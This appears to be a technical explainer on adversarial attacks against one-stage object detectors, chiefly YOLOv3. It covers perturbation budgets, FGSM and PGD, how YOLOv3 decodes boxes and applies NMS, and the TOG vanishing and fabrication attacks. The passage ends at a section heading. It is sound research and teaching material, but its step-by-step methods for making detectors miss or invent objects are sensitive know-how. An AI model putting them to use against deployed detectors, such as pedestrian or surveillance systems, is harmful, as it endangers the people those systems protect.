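# Adversarial Robustness of One-Stage Object Detectors: YOLOv3 and Its Relatives

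## Object detectors and adversarial perturbations

Object detection is the computer-vision task of finding and naming the objects in an image. For each object it finds, a detector returns a rectangle around the object (the bounding box), a class label such as "car" or "person", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Cars, robots and surveillance cameras run detectors on live video, so speed has shaped detector design about as much as accuracy has.

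An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image computed to make a model err, and it is often too faint for a person to notice. Researchers first developed the methods on image classifiers and then applied them to detectors. They have most often attacked Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3, a detector that Joseph Redmon and Ali Farhadi released in 2018.

### From one label to a list of boxes

An image classifier gives one answer per picture, and an attack either changes that answer or fails. A detector has to determine how many objects there are, and where and what each one is. In *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens*, Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020) represent the raw output as a long list of candidate boxes. Each candidate has a centre, a width and height, a probability for each class, and an objectness score, which is the network's estimate that the box contains an object.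 Most candidates are useless, so a confidence threshold removes the low-scoring ones, then non-maximum suppression (NMS) deletes boxes that overlap a more confident box too much.

The training loss, the error figure that training pushes down, has matching parts:

L = L(objectness) + L(box) + L(class)

An attacker can target any one of these terms or all of them. In detectors without a separate objectness score, the class score indicates both whether an object is present and which class it belongs to.

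Detectors come in two broad designs. A two-stage detector such as Faster R-CNN first proposes regions that are likely to contain an object, then classifies each region and refines its box. One-stage detectors (the YOLO family, SSD, RetinaNet) skip the proposals and predict boxes and classes for the whole image in a single pass. Jocher, Qiu and colleagues (2026) write in *Ultralytics YOLO26* that this change drastically cut the delay per image. Three of the four attack methods that Chow and colleagues compared manipulate the proposal step, so they cannot run directly on YOLOv3, which has no such step.

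### Budgets and what the attacker knows

Call the image x, the correct output y and the model's weights θ. The attacker looks for a perturbation δ that solves

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The L-infinity norm ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any single pixel value, so the budget ε lets every pixel value change by at most ε. Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection*, call 10/255 a typical setting, which is 10 steps on the usual 0-to-255 brightness scale.

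Values of ε are less comparable between papers than they look, because attacks apply the limit differently. Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection*, found that EBAD, an attack that combines several models, treats ε as a strict limit on the final image, while CAA, which exploits the objects' context, applies it only to each step. OSFD, which distorts the network's internal features, produced changes of 7 with ε set to 5. The norm also does not track visibility very well. OSFD's changes of 7 scored 0.19 on LPIPS, a perceptual distance where higher means more visible, while EBAD at 10 scored 0.11.

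The second part of a threat model is the attacker's access to the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the weights and can compute exact gradients. A black-box attacker lacks the weights and must either query the model and observe its outputs or build the perturbation on a substitute model and hope that it transfers. The difference in effect can be large even within one architecture. Winter and colleagues tested perturbations from TOG, the attack family of Chow and colleagues, on two implementations of YOLOv3. Accuracy fell from 78.7 to 1.9 mAP (the standard score, defined below) on the implementation used to generate the perturbations, and from 75.8 to 59.5 on the other.

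Nguyen and colleagues classify EBAD as a black-box attack. Winter and colleagues call it grey-box, meaning that the attacker has partial knowledge, because it needs the victim model's loss value as well as its detections. EBAD is black-box if the term only means "without the weights", but a deployed camera would be unlikely to expose its loss value.

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, defined a universal perturbation as a single vector v, no larger than a set limit, that changes a classifier's label for most natural images when added to them. They built v by going through 10,000 images, adding to v at each one the smallest further change that would alter that image's label, and shrinking v back to the limit whenever it grew too large. With a limit of 10 out of 255, these perturbations changed the label on 78 to 94% of unseen images, depending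 on which of six classifiers they attacked. Computing v requires full access to some model, but applying it requires only an addition, which matters for video. Chow and colleagues have since made universal perturbations for detectors, though in general these do less damage than perturbations computed for a specific image.

### One gradient step, and many

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*:

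x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

The gradient ∇ₓL has one entry per pixel value, positive where brightening the pixel would raise the loss and negative where darkening it would. The sign function keeps only the direction of each entry, so every pixel value changes by the full ε in the direction that would raise the loss.

A toy model with three pixels shows the arithmetic. The pixels are x = (0.6, 0.2, 0.8) on a 0-to-1 scale, and the logit, the raw output before the sigmoid function converts it to a score, is z = 2x₁ − x₂ + 3x₃ − 2. This gives z = 1.4 and an objectness score of 0.80. An object is present, so the loss is −log(score), and its gradient with respect to the pixels is about (−0.40, +0.20, −0.59). With ε = 8/255, or about 0.031, the step gives x′ = (0.569, 0.231, 0.769). The logit drops to 1.21 and the score to 0.77.

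That attack is weak because it involves only three pixels. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that in a linear model the logit moves by ε · m · n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of inputs. A colour image of 416 by 416 pixels has 519,168 inputs. If the average weight were only 0.001, the same ε would move the logit by about 16, enough to take a score of 0.80 to practically zero. Random noise of the same size barely moves the logit because its effects on different inputs mostly cancel. For a linear model like this one, FGSM is exact, meaning that no other perturbation within the budget does more harm. On a simple linear classifier of handwritten 3s and 7s, with a generous ε of 0.25, FGSM raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

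Deep networks are not linear, so a direction that is right at x may be wrong a short distance away. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes FGSM as a method built for speed, not for the best result, and credits Kurakin and colleagues with the obvious repair: take smaller steps and recompute the gradient each time. This is projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard:

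xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

Here α is the step size and Π is the projection, which for an L-infinity budget clips every pixel to within ε of its original value. In the toy model, four steps of 2/255 reach the edge of the budget, and clipping undoes a fifth step. To produce a particular wrong output, an attacker replaces y with that output and subtracts the step to lower its loss.

Taking more steps can make an attack much more effective on real detectors. Nguyen and colleagues ran the untargeted version of TOG against YOLOv3 with a perturbation budget of 10/255. One step cut mAP by 15% and ten steps cut it by 60%, with nearly the same measured image distortion. For Faster R-CNN, the reductions were 17% and 56%. However, extra steps increase the attacker's chosen loss, which is not mAP, so they do not always reduce mAP further. EBAD, which tries to make the detector assign wrong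 labels, cut YOLOv3's mAP by 26% with one query and by 22% with ten.

To test how close PGD gets to the worst case, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of five images. They found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, and conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still calls PGD the standard benchmark attack. But the clustering result comes from small image classifiers, and a detector's loss adds up terms from thousands of boxes, so the result is weaker evidence that PGD gets close to the worst case on detectors than people sometimes assume.

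### IoU and mAP

Scoring a detector requires a rule for when a predicted box matches a real object. Intersection over union (IoU) is the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If two boxes of 100 by 100 pixels are offset sideways by 20 pixels, their overlap is 8,000 pixels and their union is 12,000, so the IoU is 0.67. At an offset of 40 pixels, the IoU is 0.43. The usual threshold for a match is 0.5, which corresponds to a sideways offset of a third of the box's width.

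Average precision (AP) is then computed for one class at a time by sorting all boxes of that class, over the whole test set, by confidence. A box is a true positive if it matches an object that no earlier box in the list has matched, and a false positive otherwise. At each point in the list, precision is the share of boxes so far that are true positives, and recall is the share of real objects found so far. AP is the area under the curve of precision against recall, where the precision at each recall level is usually taken to be the highest precision at that level or any higher one. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of AP over the classes.

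Suppose the test set contains four cars, and the detector finds all of them with confidences 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6.

| Effect of the attack | AP for "car" at IoU 0.5 |
|---|---|
| None | 1.00 |
| One car's box disappears | 0.75 |
| A false car appears with confidence 0.95 | 0.80 |
| A false car appears with confidence 0.30 | 1.00 |
| The 0.8 box slides to an IoU of 0.43 | 0.63 |

A missed car limits recall to three quarters. A false car detected with high confidence ranks first and lowers the precision at every detection below it. The misplaced box lowers the score the most because it counts as both a false positive and a missed car. If it had shifted only enough to reduce its IoU to 0.67, this score would not have changed.

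A false car detected with low confidence doesn't lower the score if the detector has ranked every real car above it. Redmon and Farhadi (2018) criticized this property of mAP in *YOLOv3*. The metric depends only on the rank order within each class, so a detector can produce many spurious boxes and still get a perfect score. mAP can therefore understate the effect of attacks that add false boxes. PhantomSponges, which adds many false boxes while trying to keep the true ones, lowered YOLOv3's mAP by only 16% in the benchmark of Winter and colleagues, compared with 91% for OSFD.

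The term "mAP" is also ambiguous, because papers use it for two different scores. On COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs with 80 object classes, the official score averages AP over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, while the other score uses only the 0.5 threshold. YOLOv3 gets 33.0 on the first and 57.9 on the second.

### Four errors and many success rates

An attack can cause four kinds of error. The detector can miss an object that is there (vanishing), report one that isn't (fabrication), assign the wrong class but leave the box in place (mislabelling), or keep the class but move or resize the box (mislocalisation). An untargeted attack produces whichever mix of these errors is easiest to cause. Chow and colleagues show four photographs under the same untargeted attack on Faster R-CNN. The detector reported many false objects in three of them and nothing in the fourth,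 which showed two cats.

Since mAP blends all four errors, many papers also report an attack success rate, and here each goes its own way. Even within their one paper Chow and colleagues need three formulas:

- For vanishing, it is the share of originally detected boxes that no box in the attacked image overlaps enough. Labels don't matter.
- For mislabelling, it is the share of originally detected boxes that still have an overlapping partner, now with the label the attacker chose.
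- For fabrication, it is the share of images in which the detector returns more boxes than before. One extra box counts as much as a thousand, and an image that loses three real objects and gains three false ones counts as a failure.

Other papers define success differently. The patch attack DPAttack counts an image as a success only if every box in it is gone. If an attack hides four of the five objects in every image, its success rate is 80% by the vanishing formula of Chow and colleagues and 0% by DPAttack's. IoU thresholds also vary. EBAD accepts a mislabelled box at an IoU above 0.3, although 0.5 is more common. Nguyen and colleagues left success rates out of their comparison because of these differences. Winter and colleagues instead added two fixed measures to mAP, one that ignores labels and one that counts the objects found with the right label.

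### Why YOLOv3 is still the test model

YOLOv3's accuracy is no longer competitive. It scores 33.0 on COCO, while Jocher and colleagues report 40.9 to 57.5 for the five sizes of YOLO26. *Ultralytics YOLO Evolution*, a review by Sapkota and Karkee (2025, updated September 2026), gives 60.4 for the largest YOLO27 model at the usual image size and 61.2 at a larger one. The comparison table in *YOLO26* (2026) lists the transformer detector RF-DETR-XXL at 59.9.

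Attack papers have been slow to adopt newer detectors. Winter and colleagues surveyed the literature and found YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN to be by far the most used one-stage and two-stage detectors, respectively. They kept both in their own benchmark, partly because most of the available attack code supports them. The available code and the need to compare new attacks with earlier results, which are for YOLOv3, probably explain most of the delay.

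Researchers may be starting to move away from pairing Faster R-CNN with YOLOv3. *Fast Object Removal Attacks on Safety-Critical Video-based Perception Systems* (2026), which is about hiding pedestrians, pairs Faster R-CNN with YOLO26 instead. This choice affects which attacks can work as well as the baseline accuracy. YOLO26 can run without non-maximum suppression (NMS), and attacks that work by overloading or misleading that filter fail in that mode.

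## How YOLOv3 turns an image into boxes

YOLOv3 uses a trained convolutional network to compute a list of candidate boxes from the pixels, then shortens the list with two hand-written rules, a confidence threshold and non-maximum suppression (NMS). A white-box attacker can compute how every number in the list changes with every pixel. The two rules have no useful gradient because a box either passes or doesn't, so attacks on them have to work by changing their inputs, the candidate boxes' coordinates and scores.

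### Darknet-53 and the three grids

The backbone, Darknet-53, turns pixels into feature maps. A feature map is a grid with a stack of values, called channels, at each position. Darknet-53 alternates 1×1 and 3×3 convolutions, which compute each position from a small window of the previous map and use the same weights everywhere. Five of the 3×3 layers each halve the map's width and height by moving their window two positions at a time. A 416 by 416 image shrinks to 208, 104, 52, 26 and then 13 positions on a side, while the number of channels grows from 32 to 1,024. Shortcut connections add the input of each block to its output. The 53 layers in the name include a final classification layer, which the detector leaves out.

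Redmon and Farhadi report that, as an image classifier, Darknet-53 was about as accurate as the much deeper ResNet-152 (77.2% against 77.6% on ImageNet, a standard classification test) and ran twice as fast.

Each position of the 13 by 13 map stands for a square of 32 by 32 pixels, so a distant bird may take up less than one position. YOLOv3 deals with this by predicting at three scales:

1. A few more convolutions process the 13 by 13 map, and a last 1×1 layer produces the coarse predictions.
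2. The network takes the feature map from two layers before that output and upsamples it to 26 by 26. It then concatenates the result with a 26 by 26 map from earlier in Darknet-53, which means stacking the channels of both. More convolutions produce the medium predictions.
3. The same procedure, repeated once, gives the fine predictions on a 52 by 52 grid.

The upsampled features carry more information about what an object is, while the earlier features carry more about exactly where its edges are. YOLOv3 scores 18.3 on COCO's small objects, compared with 5.0 for YOLOv2, its predecessor, though the new backbone probably accounts for some of that gain.

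In YOLOv3, information passes between the scales only from coarse to fine. All three sets of predictions depend on the deepest feature map, so a perturbation that corrupts this map can disturb all three grids. *YOLO Architecture Explained*, a guide by Ultralytics, the company behind YOLOv5, notes that YOLOv5 added a second path from fine to coarse.

### Counting the candidates

Every grid cell outputs three boxes, and each box starts from an anchor, a preset width and height. Redmon and Farhadi obtained nine anchors by clustering the sizes of the boxes in the training data, and they admit that they chose nine clusters and three scales more or less arbitrarily. The configuration file published by OpenMMLab, which maintains a widely used set of vision models, lists which anchors go with which grid:

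| Grid | Pixels per cell | Anchors (pixels) | Cells | Boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 × 13 | 32 | 116×90, 156×198, 373×326 | 169 | 507 |
| 26 × 26 | 16 | 30×61, 62×45, 59×119 | 676 | 2,028 |
| 52 × 52 | 8 | 10×13, 16×30, 33×23 | 2,704 | 8,112 |
| Total | | | 3,549 | 10,647 |

Each box has 85 numbers: four coordinates, one objectness score and 80 class scores, one for each COCO class. With three boxes per cell, the output has 255 channels, which is the depth of the last convolution (52 × 52 × 255) in the layer printout on the project's web page, *YOLO*. The three grids together contain 904,995 numbers, more than the 519,168 pixel values in the input image.

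The number of candidate boxes depends on the image size, because larger inputs produce larger grids. YOLOv3 produces 22,743 candidates at 608 by 608, the size used for its published COCO scores, and 25,200 at 640 by 640. A photograph rarely shows more than a few dozen objects, so nearly all candidates cover background. About three quarters of all candidates are on the fine grid, which has small anchors.

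### Decoding one box

The four raw coordinates are t_x, t_y, t_w and t_h. If the cell is s pixels wide and lies c_x columns and c_y rows from the top left corner of the grid, and the anchor measures p_w by p_h, then the box has

centre: s · (c_x + σ(t_x)) pixels across, s · (c_y + σ(t_y)) pixels down

size: p_w · exp(t_w) pixels wide, p_h · exp(t_h) pixels high

where exp(t) stands for e^t and σ is the sigmoid, whose output always lies between 0 and 1.

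For example, if the 116 by 90 anchor in cell (6, 7) of the coarse grid, counting from zero, has raw outputs t_x = t_y = t_h = 0 and t_w = 0.2, the box's centre is at (6.5, 7.5) cells, because σ(0) = 0.5. Multiplying by the cell size of 32 pixels puts the centre at pixel (208, 240). The width is 116 × e^0.2 ≈ 142 pixels, and the height stays at 90. The box runs from about 137 to 279 horizontally and from 195 to 285 vertically.

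The sigmoid keeps the centre inside its cell whatever the value of t_x. Redmon and Farhadi kept it for accuracy, after a linear output lowered mAP by a couple of points, but it also limits attacks. The centre of the example box can move at most 16 pixels in each direction, and even if it moves that far both sideways and down, the IoU with the original box is still 0.57. Width and height have no such limit. Raising t_w by 0.69 doubles the width, which alone reduces the IoU to 0.5, so an attacker gains more from stretching large boxes than from shifting them. Shifting affects small boxes more. A 10 by 13 box on the fine grid can move only 4 pixels sideways, but that reduces its IoU to 0.43.

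YOLOv3's boxes also fit objects fairly loosely before any attack. Its AP on COCO falls from 57.9 at an IoU threshold of 0.5 to 34.4 at 0.75, while the best RetinaNet model in the same comparison falls from 61.1 to 44.1. A box that starts at an IoU of 0.6 with the real object needs to shift much less than a tighter box before it counts as a miss.

### Which boxes learn what

During training, YOLOv3 sorts the candidate boxes for each image into three groups. It assigns each real object the box whose anchor overlaps the object best. It ignores any other box that overlaps an object by more than 0.5, so that box adds no objectness loss. All remaining boxes count as background.

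Suppose the worked example is exactly right and the image contains a single object of 142 by 90 pixels centred at (208, 240). With every anchor placed at the centre of its cell, the 116 by 90 anchor in cell (6, 7) has the highest IoU with the object, 0.82, so training assigns the object to that box. The same anchor in the adjacent cells to the left and right has an IoU of 0.60, so training ignores those two boxes. No other anchor reaches 0.5, so training treats the remaining 10,644 boxes as background.

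Let A be the assigned boxes, B the background boxes, o the objectness score and p_c the score for class c, with y_c equal to 1 if the object belongs to class c and 0 otherwise. A hat marks the correct value of a raw coordinate, which comes from running the decoding equations backwards (here t̂_w = ln(142/116) = 0.2). Leaving aside any weights between the terms, the description by Redmon and Farhadi amounts to

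L(box) = Σ_A [ (t̂_x − t_x)² + (t̂_y − t_y)² + (t̂_w − t_w)² + (t̂_h − t_h)² ]

L(objectness) = − Σ_A log o − Σ_B log(1 − o)

L(class) = − Σ_A Σ_c [ y_c log p_c + (1 − y_c) log(1 − p_c) ]

The original paper is clear that background boxes, which are not assigned to any object, incur only objectness loss. A patch of sky has no correct width or class, so there is nothing to compare the other 84 numbers with. Terven and Cordova-Esparza (2023), in *A Comprehensive Review of YOLO Architectures in Computer Vision*, say instead that unassigned boxes incur only classification loss. That could hardly work, because nothing would then push the objectness of background boxes towards zero.

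This design may also have made training easier. Redmon and Farhadi tried focal loss, which RetinaNet uses to keep the many easy background boxes from dominating training, but it lowered mAP by about 2 points. They tentatively suggest that YOLOv3 already avoids most of the problem because background boxes add no class loss.

Training never corrects a box's coordinates and class scores on images where that box is background, so a low objectness score is the only thing training provides to keep the box out of the results. If an attacker's perturbation raises that score, the box may appear with whatever size and label the network happens to produce. Nearly all the objectness terms in the training loss belong to background boxes, so an attacker who simply maximises that loss is mostly trying to create false objects, at least by number of terms.

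In the example, the ignored boxes to the left and right of the assigned box cover almost the same object, and training does nothing to lower their objectness. They will often detect the object too, which is probably a large part of why YOLOv3 needs to filter out duplicates.

### Class scores without a softmax

YOLOv3 passes each of the 80 class logits through its own sigmoid. Most image classifiers instead end in a softmax, which forces the class scores to add up to 1. Redmon and Farhadi found the softmax unnecessary for accuracy and wanted to allow overlapping labels, such as "woman" and "person" in the Open Images dataset.

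The difference shows up when an attacker changes a single logit. Suppose a box has logits of 2 for "dog", 1 for "cat" and −3 for "car", and a perturbation raises "cat" to 3:

| | Dog | Cat | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, before | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.00 |
| Softmax, after | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.00 |
| Separate sigmoids, before | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.05 |
| Separate sigmoids, after | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Raising the "cat" logit would lower the probability of "dog" under a softmax, but with separate sigmoids "dog" stays at 0.88. If the software reports only the highest class, the label changes to "cat" in both cases. If it reports every class above the threshold, the sigmoid version still outputs the correct label alongside the wrong one, and an attacker who wants to remove the correct label has to lower the "dog" logit too.

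### Confidence and the threshold

The confidence compared with the threshold is a box's objectness multiplied by its highest class score. A box with an objectness of 0.8 and a top class score of 0.9 has a confidence of 0.72.

Many implementations check objectness alone before they check the product of objectness and class score. The supplement to the attack paper *Phantom Sponges* gives this order for the YOLO pipeline, with the same threshold at both steps. The extra check saves time without changing the result, because a class score never exceeds 1 and so the product can't be larger than the objectness. Attacks that make objects vanish exploit the fact that a box whose objectness falls below the threshold is discarded for all 80 classes, however high its class scores are.

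Whoever deploys the model can change the threshold. AMD's *yolo_v3_param* (2023), a page in the manual for the company's Vitis AI software, lists values of 0.3 for confidence and 0.45 for NMS, which users can modify. The confidence threshold affects how hard an attack is. To delete the box above at a threshold of 0.5 without changing the class score, an attacker has to lower objectness to 0.56, which means lowering its logit by about 1.2. At a threshold of 0.3, objectness has to fall to 0.33 and the logit by about 2.1. Lowering the threshold makes it harder to hide objects but easier to create false ones.

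An attacker may know a detector's weights but not its threshold. In *Daedalus*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2019) examined 1,696 object-detection projects on GitHub and found that many load the same public weights.

### Non-maximum suppression

The boxes that pass the threshold still include duplicates. NMS removes them with a greedy procedure, one that takes the best available box at each step and never revises the choice. The version that Wang and colleagues describe handles each class separately:

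1. Sort the remaining boxes of the class by confidence.
2. Move the most confident box to the final results.
3. Delete every other box of the class whose IoU with that box exceeds the NMS threshold.
4. If any boxes are left, go back to step 2. Otherwise, start on the next class.

With a threshold of 0.5, NMS deletes the less confident of the two 100 by 100 boxes from the earlier IoU example when they are 20 pixels apart (IoU 0.67) and keeps both when they are 40 pixels apart (IoU 0.43). NMS cannot distinguish overlapping boxes around one person from overlapping boxes around two people standing close together, so it sometimes deletes a correct detection even on a clean image.

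The procedure is greedy, so its result depends on the order of the boxes. For example, three such boxes might lie in a row, each 20 pixels to the right of the last, with confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. The procedure keeps the left box and deletes the middle one (IoU 0.67) but not the right one (IoU 0.43), so two boxes remain. If the left box's confidence falls to 0.75 and nothing else changes, the middle box comes first. Its IoU with each neighbour is 0.67, so the procedure deletes both and one box remains. A perturbation can therefore change how many objects the detector reports without pushing any box across the confidence threshold.

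NMS filters boxes only by overlap, so boxes that shrink until they no longer touch all stay in the results. Daedalus exploits this weakness. NMS also slows down when many candidates reach it. In the *Phantom Sponges* tests, only about 80 candidates reached NMS on a clean image, but the attack could raise that number to about 19,000. If all 10,647 boxes of a 416 by 416 image passed the threshold in the same class and none overlapped, NMS would have to compare about 57 million pairs.

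### What later versions changed

YOLOv4 and YOLOv5, both from 2020, kept the anchors and the objectness score. According to Terven and Cordova-Esparza, YOLOv4 began matching several anchors to one object, and YOLOv5 added a tool that refits the anchors to the user's own data before training. An attack written for YOLOv3's outputs needs little rewriting for either model.

YOLOv8 changed this layout. Its head has no anchors, and each grid point predicts one box directly. A 640 by 640 image gives 8,400 candidates (80² + 40² + 20²), a third of the earlier number. Separate layers compute the box and the class scores. There is no objectness score, so the highest class score serves as the confidence. This may not make objects harder to hide, because a typical box has one high class score, which an attacker can lower much as they would have lowered objectness.

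YOLOv8 also changed how the network expresses a box. For each of the four sides, it predicts probabilities over 16 bins, numbered 0 to 15. The average of the bin numbers, weighted by these probabilities and multiplied by the cell size, gives the distance to that side. Jocher and colleagues point out that this caps the distance at 15 cells, which is 480 pixels on the coarse grid and 120 on the fine one. YOLOv3's exponential has no cap. The cap could limit how far an attacker can inflate a box on the fine grid, but it hardly matters on the coarse grid, where it allows boxes 960 pixels wide, larger than the image. YOLO26 removed the bins to make the head smaller, which also removed the cap.

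These changes have made the name "YOLOv3" ambiguous. Ultralytics' *YOLOv3 and YOLOv3u* describes a variant, YOLOv3u, that keeps the original backbone and neck (the layers that combine the three scales) but uses YOLOv8's head, which has no anchors or objectness score. Current releases of the company's main software package load YOLOv3u when a user asks for YOLOv3. An attack on objectness can't run on that model without changes, and two papers that report results on "YOLOv3" may have attacked different heads. Ultralytics calls YOLOv3u more robust, meaning that it copes better with objects of different sizes and shapes, but gives no results under attack.

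YOLOv10, which a group at Tsinghua University released in May 2024, was the first YOLO model designed to run without NMS, according to Ultralytics' *YOLO26 vs YOLOv10*. The model trains two heads on the same features. One learns from several matching boxes per object, as most detectors do. The other learns from exactly one, and training treats the near-duplicates as background instead of ignoring them, so this head learns to output one box per object.

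YOLO26, released in January 2026, has the same two heads. Its NMS-free head returns at most 300 boxes per image, each with one class and one confidence. Jocher and colleagues present that head as the default, but Ultralytics' *New Release*, the notes for the package's current version, 8.4.142, lists the head with NMS as the default because it is more accurate. Users have to switch NMS off themselves. YOLO26 models score 40.9 to 57.5 on COCO with NMS and 40.1 to 56.9 without it.

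This matters for any claim that new YOLO models are immune to attacks on NMS. YOLO26 runs NMS by default, and some users who try to turn it off will still be running it. Ultralytics lists several export formats for phones and small devices, including Edge TPU and Qualcomm QNN, that fall back to the head with NMS because they can't perform the operations the NMS-free head needs. A robustness result for YOLO26 means little unless we know which head was tested.

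YOLO26 is the newest model available for download from Ultralytics, which has announced YOLO27 but has released no weights and set no launch date. *Optimizing YOLO27, YOLO26, YOLO11, and YOLOv8 for Fine-Grained Small-Object Detection and Segmentation* (Sapkota and Karkee, 2026) describes the planned design. The two small models keep a convolutional network with a choice of NMS or NMS-free output. The medium and large models instead use object queries, which are learned vectors that a transformer decoder turns into boxes. If the release follows this plan, "YOLO27" will cover two different kinds of detector, and attack results on a small model may not carry over to a large one.

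### Where each error can enter

| Output or filter | What the attacker does | Error | Later versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objectness score | Lowers it on boxes that cover an object | Vanishing | No separate score from YOLOv8 on; the class scores take over its role |
| Objectness score | Raises it on background boxes | Fabrication | As above |
| Class scores | Raises a wrong class above the right one | Mislabelling | Still separate sigmoids in YOLOv8's successors; lowering all of them now also makes the object vanish |
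| Centre (t_x, t_y) | Shifts the box within its cell | Mislocalisation, mostly of small boxes | Replaced by distances to the four sides |
| Size (t_w, t_h) | Stretches or shrinks the box | Mislocalisation | Capped in YOLOv8 and YOLO11, uncapped again in YOLO26 |
| Confidence threshold | Pushes boxes just below or above it | Vanishing or fabrication | Still present, with or without NMS |
| NMS, overlap test | Shrinks boxes until they no longer overlap | Fabrication (many duplicates) | Absent from the NMS-free heads of YOLOv10 and YOLO26 |
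| NMS, ranking | Makes a badly placed box more confident than the good one it overlaps | Mislocalisation | As above |
| NMS, running time | Sends thousands of boxes through the threshold | Fabrication and delay | YOLO26's NMS-free head returns at most 300 boxes |

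## Making objects disappear through the objectness score

In YOLOv3, a box's confidence is its objectness multiplied by its highest class score, so lowering either score can remove the box. For example, suppose a box around a dog has an objectness logit of 2 and a "dog" logit of 3. The sigmoid turns these into scores of 0.88 and 0.95, and the confidence is 0.84. If a perturbation lowers the objectness logit to −1, objectness falls to 0.27 and confidence to 0.26. At a threshold of 0.5 the software discards the box, although its score for "dog" is still 0.95.

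The attacker could also lower the class score, or both scores together. These are the changes that would bring the confidence down to 0.5:

| What the attacker lowers | Drop needed |
|---|---|
| Objectness logit only | 1.9 |
| "Dog" logit only | 2.7 |
| Both logits equally | 1.5 each |

Lowering one class score may not remove the detection, because confidence uses the highest of the 80 class scores. If the same box scores 0.7 for "cat", pushing "dog" to zero leaves a "cat" detection with a confidence of 0.62. Lowering objectness avoids this problem.

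Objectness isn't always the easier score to attack, though. A small change in either logit changes the logarithm of the confidence at a rate of one minus the corresponding score, which here is 0.12 for objectness and 0.05 for the class. The attacker therefore gains more by lowering whichever score is further from 1. *Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores* (2025) compared ways to hide products and found that lowering both scores together worked best in every case.

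### Why one box is not enough

An object usually has several strong candidate boxes. The 142 by 90 object from the earlier example covers an area of about 12 coarse cells, 50 medium cells and 200 fine cells, which makes nearly 800 candidates at three boxes per cell. Most have objectness close to zero because their anchors are the wrong size or their cells are far from the object's centre. But the neighbouring boxes that training ignored may score nearly as high as the assigned box, and boxes on the medium grid can also stretch to fit the object.

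On a clean image, NMS hides these duplicates. Suppose three heavily overlapping boxes have confidences of 0.84, 0.75 and 0.65. NMS keeps the first and deletes the others. If an attack lowers only the first box to 0.26, the threshold removes it before NMS runs, NMS keeps the 0.75 box, and the detector still reports a dog. Xu, Wang and Lu (2026), in *Can Attack Difficulty Be Characterized Before Optimization?*, call this detection regeneration. The object disappears only if

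max over candidates i covering the object of (oᵢ · max over classes c of pᵢ,c) < threshold

where o is objectness and p is a class score. The condition applies to all three grids together. Corrupting the deepest feature map, which they share, may not be enough, because the medium and fine grids also use earlier features. An attack that works only on the current best box may have to chase one runner-up after another.

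### The TOG family

Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *TOG*, avoid this chase by using the detector's own training loss, which covers all the candidates. TOG stands for "targeted adversarial objectness gradient". Training holds the images fixed and adjusts the weights to lower the loss. TOG holds the weights fixed and adjusts the image:

x′ₜ₊₁ = Π( x′ₜ − α · sign(∇ₓ L\*(x′ₜ; O\*, W)) )

This is the PGD update with the step subtracted. W stands for the weights, O\* is a list of detections that the attacker substitutes for the correct answer, and L\* is the training loss L or its negative. The choice of O\* and L\* determines the attack:

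| Form | Target O\* | Loss L\* | Intended result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanishing | Empty list | L | No detections |
| Fabrication | The model's detections on the clean image | −L | Many false objects |
| Mislabelling | The same detections with wrong labels | L | Correct boxes, wrong classes |
| Universal | Empty list, for many images in turn | L | One perturbation that hides objects in any image |

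For mislabelling, the attacker can choose any wrong label. Chow and colleagues tested the class with the second-highest score and the class with the lowest. The universal form builds one perturbation for all images by adding to it one image at a time, much as Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues did for classifiers, except that each addition is meant to make objects vanish. It stops when a chosen share of the objects has vanished or after a set number of passes.

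None of these attacks needs human labels, because the target is either empty or a copy of the model's own output. An attacker who has the weights can therefore use any photograph.

### What an empty target does to the loss

YOLOv3's loss has box and class terms only for boxes that the target assigns to an object. An empty target assigns none, so these terms disappear, along with the part of the objectness term that rewards high scores on real objects. What remains, with b for the fixed weight that Chow and colleagues put on background boxes, is

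L = −b · Σᵢ log(1 − oᵢ)

with the sum running over all 10,647 candidates. Coordinates and class scores have dropped out, and the attack lowers objectness and nothing else. The weight b no longer matters either, because it only rescales the gradient and the sign function discards scale.

The slope of this loss with respect to a box's objectness logit is b · oᵢ, so each box influences the update in proportion to its current score. A box at 0.88 has 880 times as much influence as a background box at 0.001. Once the attack has pushed the strong box down to 0.27, its influence has fallen by more than two thirds, and any runner-up still at 0.7 has more influence, which helps against regeneration. The empty target also disables YOLOv3's rule of ignoring boxes that overlap an object, since the target contains no objects. Neighbouring boxes that were ignored during training therefore contribute fully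 to the loss.

The loss is still an imperfect measure of the attacker's goal because it does not account for the confidence threshold, so the attack uses part of its budget on boxes that the software would discard anyway. Background boxes can also add up. Ten thousand of them at 0.001 would have a combined weight of 10, although they are spread over the whole image and may pull individual pixels in different directions.

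Fabrication behaves differently because it raises the loss against the original detections. It pushes the logit of a background box up, again in proportion to oᵢ, so the push gets stronger as the score rises. If a box detects a real object, the attack pushes its logit down in proportion to 1 − oᵢ, so the push gets stronger as the score falls. The same attack can therefore create false objects and erase real ones. *On Feasibility of Intent Obfuscating Attacks* (2024) calls this use of TOG the untargeted attack, which is probably the more accurate name.

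### Erasing one object and keeping the rest

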